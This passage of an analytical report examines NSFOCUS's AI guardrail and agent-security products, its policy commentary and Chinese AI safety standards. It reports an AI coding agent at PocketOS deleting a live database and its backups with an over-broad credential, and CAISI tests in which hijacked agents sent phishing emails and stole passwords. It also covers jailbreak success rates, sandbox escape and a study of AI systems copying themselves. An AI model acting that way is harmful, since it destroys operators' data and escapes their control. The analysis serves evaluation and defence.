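The guardrail is the company's main protection for a model in use. AI-UTM, the version on its English site, sits in front of the model or the application that calls it. NSFOCUS describes three stages of filtering. A list of more than 300,000 sensitive words catches obvious cases within milliseconds. The company's own language model, NSFGPT, checks for the same content phrased differently. A memory of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) lets the filter judge a request in the context of the earlier conversation. AI-UTM also blocks ordinary web attacks and limits each user's computing power so one user can't exhaust it.

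In its annual report, NSFOCUS writes that the guardrail identifies risky content with an accuracy of over 99%. Its English product page uses the same figure for a different task, identifying sensitive information such as personal data. The annual report also gives 99% for how accurately a third product, which monitors connections between programs, identifies sensitive information. The company may have measured all three, but it publishes no test set or definition of accuracy for any of them.

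The definition matters here, as it does for the company's false alarm rate for software flaws, because most of what people type into a chatbot is harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and that the guardrail misses 1% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are assumptions, not NSFOCUS's figures. The guardrail would catch 99 harmful prompts but also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, would be right.

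The filter's overall accuracy would still be 99%. A filter that never blocked anything would score 99.9%, because it would be right about every harmless prompt. If a tenth of all prompts were harmful, about 92% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates. NSFOCUS would therefore need to publish both error rates, and a customer would need to estimate how many harmful prompts to expect.

False alarms also affect users, because the guardrail can replace a model's answer with a safe reply of its own. In the first example, up to 999 people with harmless questions might get a stock response. An operator can loosen the filter to reduce false alarms, but more harmful prompts will then get through. Attackers also reword prompts until one passes, and a test on ordinary prompts doesn't measure how often that works.

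### Products for agents

A guardrail that checks prompts and answers can miss an agent that does damage without producing a forbidden word. On 12 October 2026 NSFOCUS launched two security products for agents. 金融界's *绿盟科技发布的两款AI智能体安全产品分别用于上线前安全评估与部署后运行防护* (2026), another AI-generated article from the site, describes them as a red-team agent called 天元智衡 (Tianyuan Zhiheng), which tests agents before deployment, and 清风卫 AI-DR, which protects them afterwards. NSFOCUS argues that companies must move from controlling a model's output to restricting an agent's actions.

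金融界 illustrates the argument with an accident at PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its AI coding agent was working on a problem in a test environment when it used a credential with far too many permissions and deleted the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. No attacker was involved, so there was no malicious prompt for a filter to block.

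Ordinary software follows steps set by its designers, who can require a permission check or human approval at each important one. An agent instead chooses its own steps, and 金融界 lists several weaknesses that make those choices unreliable: models confuse instructions with data, pursue the wrong objective, invent facts and forget earlier context. Better models alone are unlikely to remove all of these weaknesses.

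The PocketOS case supports NSFOCUS's argument, but it is weaker support for buying a new product. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and a separate backup would have limited the harm. Both precautions are old, and they work whichever route the agent takes because they protect the database without relying on predictions of the agent's behaviour.

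Runtime monitoring is more useful when an agent needs broad permissions to do its job. In January 2026 NSFOCUS had already announced a component that models an agent's responsibilities, monitors its tool use and automatically blocks actions outside those responsibilities. Like the guardrail, such a monitor can raise more false alarms than correct ones even with a low error rate, because an agent may make thousands of harmless tool calls for every destructive one. A false alarm can also do more harm than one from the guardrail, because stopping an agent halfway through a task may leave a payment or database change unfinished.

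Guo Guangzheng, a product manager at NSFOCUS, bases the company's account of agent risks on tests in real environments. Guo names three risks: weaknesses common to different kinds of agents, unsafe "skills" (add-on abilities), and agents escaping the sandbox meant to contain them. 金融界 reports no figures from those tests or for how often AI-DR stops a harmful action or blocks a legitimate one.

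## Policy commentary and NSFOCUS's place among Chinese publishers on AI safety

In the policy part of its annual report, NSFOCUS summarises five measures from China and five from the United States, and adds an "NSFOCUS comment" (绿盟简评) on each one's background, main changes and likely effects. One of the Chinese measures and two of the American ones concern AI.

NSFOCUS's commentary often lists new business among the likely effects of a policy. When China's internet regulator revised its guide to sending data abroad, NSFOCUS predicted more demand for consultants, training and monitoring tools. This prediction is useful to a reader planning a budget, but NSFOCUS sells to the same market.

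The company also sorts each country's policy documents by subject. AI accounts for 11.7% of the Chinese documents and 28% of the 107 American ones. These percentages don't show which government was more active on AI, because NSFOCUS gives no total for the Chinese documents and selected the American ones itself.

### Three policy comments

On 5 May 2025 CNCERT, China's national emergency response centre for the internet, announced a round of tests of AI for cybersecurity. The seven tasks included filtering false alerts, spotting attacks in network traffic, checking a model's output for risky content and finding abnormal credit card activity.

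NSFOCUS compares CNCERT's 2025 tests with those of 2024, the first year. CNCERT invited participants privately in 2024 but issued a public notice in 2025. Only the alert-filtering task carried over. CNCERT also said results could count in science awards and the selection of talent. NSFOCUS argues that open tests are more convincing than the lists of exemplary projects that ministries usually draw up, because the tests measure how well a product works. It expects them to become an "arena" for suppliers and a "shopping cart" for buyers.

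The argument is sound and applies to NSFOCUS too. The company's own triage agent filters alerts, and an outside test could show how many real attacks the agent discards. NSFOCUS doesn't mention whether it took part.

The second comment concerns the order on AI that Donald Trump signed in January 2025. NSFOCUS identifies four changes from Joe Biden's policy: innovation replaces safety as the priority, Biden's 2023 order on AI safety is revoked, officials must review everything done under it, and international cooperation weakens. The 2023 order had required developers of potentially dangerous systems to share safety test results with the government before release.

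NSFOCUS contradicts itself when it writes that the new order directly abolished Biden's, because it also explains, correctly, that Trump had already revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day in office. The new order dealt with what remained, such as instructions to federal agencies on using and buying AI. NSFOCUS cites no provision for the fourth change, which seems to rest on its general view of Trump's politics.

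The comment also suggests that Washington had lost interest in AI security. In a later chapter, NSFOCUS says the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats secure and robust AI as a core activity. The two accounts are compatible if the administration dropped duties on developers but still wanted AI that resists attack, but NSFOCUS doesn't connect them.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

The third case also came from the Action Plan, which directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, to evaluate advanced Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the main results on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

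CAISI gave agents a task and exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them from it. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on advanced American models. In a simulated environment, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In a separate test using a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

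The second result is easier to interpret because NIST gives both rates. A ratio of 12 alone could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, and the difference would matter to anyone deciding whether to use such an agent.

NSFOCUS repeats these figures without disputing them. It sees the evaluation as an attempt to raise confidence in American AI and win support for Trump's policies, and it expects harm to DeepSeek's suppliers, partners and market. It concludes that the evaluation ties technical testing closely to national strategy.

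NIST's announcement supports that reading, since in it Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" and refers to "adversary AI". A political motive is a good reason to check a measurement, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. NSFOCUS was well placed to check, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models and NSFOCUS sells a platform for jailbreak tests, but it reports no such test.

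The company also changes two of the findings when it reports them. According to NIST, one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NSFOCUS says instead that DeepSeek's model cost 35% more. If the American model costs 65 yuan, DeepSeek's costs 100, or about 54% more, so the error makes DeepSeek look less expensive than NIST found.

The other change is probably deliberate. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading "CCP narratives" (those of the Chinese Communist Party) as the American models did. NSFOCUS calls these "political narratives" and doesn't mention the party. A listed company in Beijing has obvious reasons to do this, but readers who rely on the Chinese summary won't learn what NIST was measuring.

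### How Chinese rules set the agenda

Chinese regulators test for different things. Their main technical standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but it supports the registration of AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, so a company that wants to launch such a service has good reason to follow it.

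The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to spreading harmful false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial offences, such as disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of people's rights, including privacy and reputation.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medicine and finance, where an answer may be inaccurate or simply no help.

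To test a model, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of the questions, and software checks at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers in each check must be acceptable. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

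The standard is less exact about attackers. Providers must watch for malicious inputs and check regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. But the standard suggests assessing both only by inspecting plans, logs and records. The State Administration for Market Regulation sets no minimum score for resisting jailbreaks and doesn't require the question bank to include them. A model could therefore pass the content test and still fail badly in a test like CAISI's.

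This helps explain why content takes up so much of NSFOCUS's work. AI-Scan follows the 31 categories, and the guardrail's word list and stock replies suit a provider that must keep forbidden answers below a fixed share. 绿盟科技 also advises companies to register their algorithms and models, and to buy any testing, document review and guidance they need to do so, but it doesn't explain who has to register. The standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, which would exclude an assistant that a bank provides only to its staff.

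The consultancy 数世咨询, which surveys Chinese security suppliers, also regards compliance as the main force behind the market for protecting large models. It expects business needs to become a second force as companies rely more on the models and their data.

It is unclear how strictly regulators will enforce the standard. In the introduction to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The word *anquan* can be translated as either "security" or "safety", and the standard's official English title has "security requirements" while CSET writes "safety requirements".

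The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) is a mandatory standard, in force since 1 September 2025. It covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels inside the file. NSFOCUS welcomes the labelling rules as a way to trace content from creation to circulation, but it lists no labelling function for the three AI protection products in its annual report.

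The national AI Safety Governance Framework is broader, setting out risks and principles rather than pass marks. According to NSFOCUS, version 2.0, published in 2025, classifies risks more finely, matches controls to the level of risk and covers more of a system's life cycle. The company lists the framework among the benchmarks for its compliance tests.

NSFOCUS cites the 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law to support both of its AI product lines. In the chapter on AI for defence, it presents the amendment as state support for using AI in security. In the chapter on protecting AI, it points to the amendment's call to monitor and regulate AI risks. Both readings are fair, since the amendment covers both subjects.

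### Who drafts the standards

NSFOCUS is not among the 41 organisations that the State Administration for Market Regulation lists as drafters of GB/T 45654. The list includes its competitors 360, Sangfor and Topsec, as well as CNCERT, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, so DeepSeek helped write the standard for services like its own. Qi'anxin is also absent, which suggests that absence is weak evidence of a company's lack of expertise. However, drafters learn the test requirements early and can argue over them.

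In the annual report, NSFOCUS says it took part in standards work on critical infrastructure, such as power and telecom networks, and co-led a study of cloud security in finance. It does not mention working on AI standards or signing any industry commitment on AI safety.

NSFOCUS is also missing from China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）*, a white paper on governing AI safety by twelve companies, universities and research centres, including 360 and Qi'anxin.

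### Other Chinese publishers

For 360's 2024 report on vulnerabilities in large-model software, its researchers looked for flaws in the code of open-source projects. This method can prove that an attacker could break a particular program, but it can't show how many copies attackers can reach. Xingyun's scans can estimate that number but can't prove that the program is breakable, so someone assessing the danger would need both.

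Qi'anxin's magazine is more like NSFOCUS's output, since both combine scans, accounts of incidents reported elsewhere and advice from a company that sells protection. The magazine's best-known figure is the share of Ollama servers without a login, which NSFOCUS's counts don't show. NSFOCUS covers more kinds of software and shows which cloud companies host it. Its annual report also has a wider scope than a single-topic magazine issue, but the AI chapters are thin as a result.

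Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published a joint report on large-model security in 2024. They divided the field much as NSFOCUS does, into protecting models and using them for protection. The report is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before DeepSeek's R1 and before MCP spread. China Unicom's white paper is a later joint publication of the same kind.

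A joint report can draw on companies that build and host models as well as those that secure them. Alibaba Cloud, for example, develops its own models and hosts the largest share of the Dify instances that Xingyun found. NSFOCUS sees most such systems from outside, which gives it some independence from model developers but less knowledge of how they train and test their models.

Outside recognition is limited evidence of the quality of NSFOCUS's research. The market analysts IDC and Gartner have both listed the company, IDC in a roadmap of October 2026, but such listings concern products and market position and don't involve checking a server count or repeating a model test. Market surveys can also depend on information from suppliers. 数世咨询, for example, includes only suppliers that agree to an interview and promise that their data are true.

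Academic citations of NSFOCUS's work on large models would be better evidence, but they are hard to find. The main example is the 2025 paper whose algorithm is based on the company's risk matrix. Foreign specialists in Chinese AI policy need NSFOCUS less, since they can read the standards directly or in translations such as CSET's.

### Loss of control, deception and alignment

NSFOCUS (绿盟科技) devotes one short paragraph in about 180 pages to loss of human control over AI (失控). In a review of developments abroad, it mentions loss of control alongside misuse and urges foreign companies and institutions to improve supervision and monitoring, but doesn't explain how control might be lost. The matching review of China discusses data protection and model reliability instead. The chapter on satellites also uses 失控, but for spacecraft that no longer respond to their operators' commands.

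NSFOCUS mentions alignment (对齐), which means training a model to act as its developers intend, only as a defence that jailbreaks bypass. It uses "deception" (欺骗) for what attackers do to their victims, for example with forged video calls, and doesn't discuss whether a model might mislead its own developers. Its scan for backdoors comes closest to that question, but a backdoor normally comes from a person tampering with the model.

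NSFOCUS's other 2026 publications have a similar emphasis. Its *2026 Cybersecurity Trend Report* divides AI security into the security of systems, content, operations and agents. In a July announcement of its research on hacking groups, NSFOCUS (2026) says AI makes attackers stealthier and more destructive.

NSFOCUS went further at the October launch of its agent products, where it warned about agents escaping their sandbox. Such escapes are a practical form of the control problem, but NSFOCUS treats them as a matter of permissions and monitoring rather than of the goals a model has learned.

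The emphasis makes commercial sense because most of NSFOCUS's customers use models that someone else trained. They can filter a model's answers and limit what it can access, but they have little influence over its training.

Other Chinese institutions give these risks more attention. Version 2.0 of the national framework includes preventing loss of control among its principles, though 绿盟科技 leaves this out of its summary. In December 2024, Pan Xudong, Yang Min and two colleagues at Fudan University tested whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help. A system built on a Meta model produced a separate, working copy in 50% of trials, and one built on an Alibaba model did so in 90%. The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves, so the results don't show whether they would do so without being told. Pan and Yang are also among the named drafters of GB/T 45654, whose list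 of 31 risks doesn't include self-copying.
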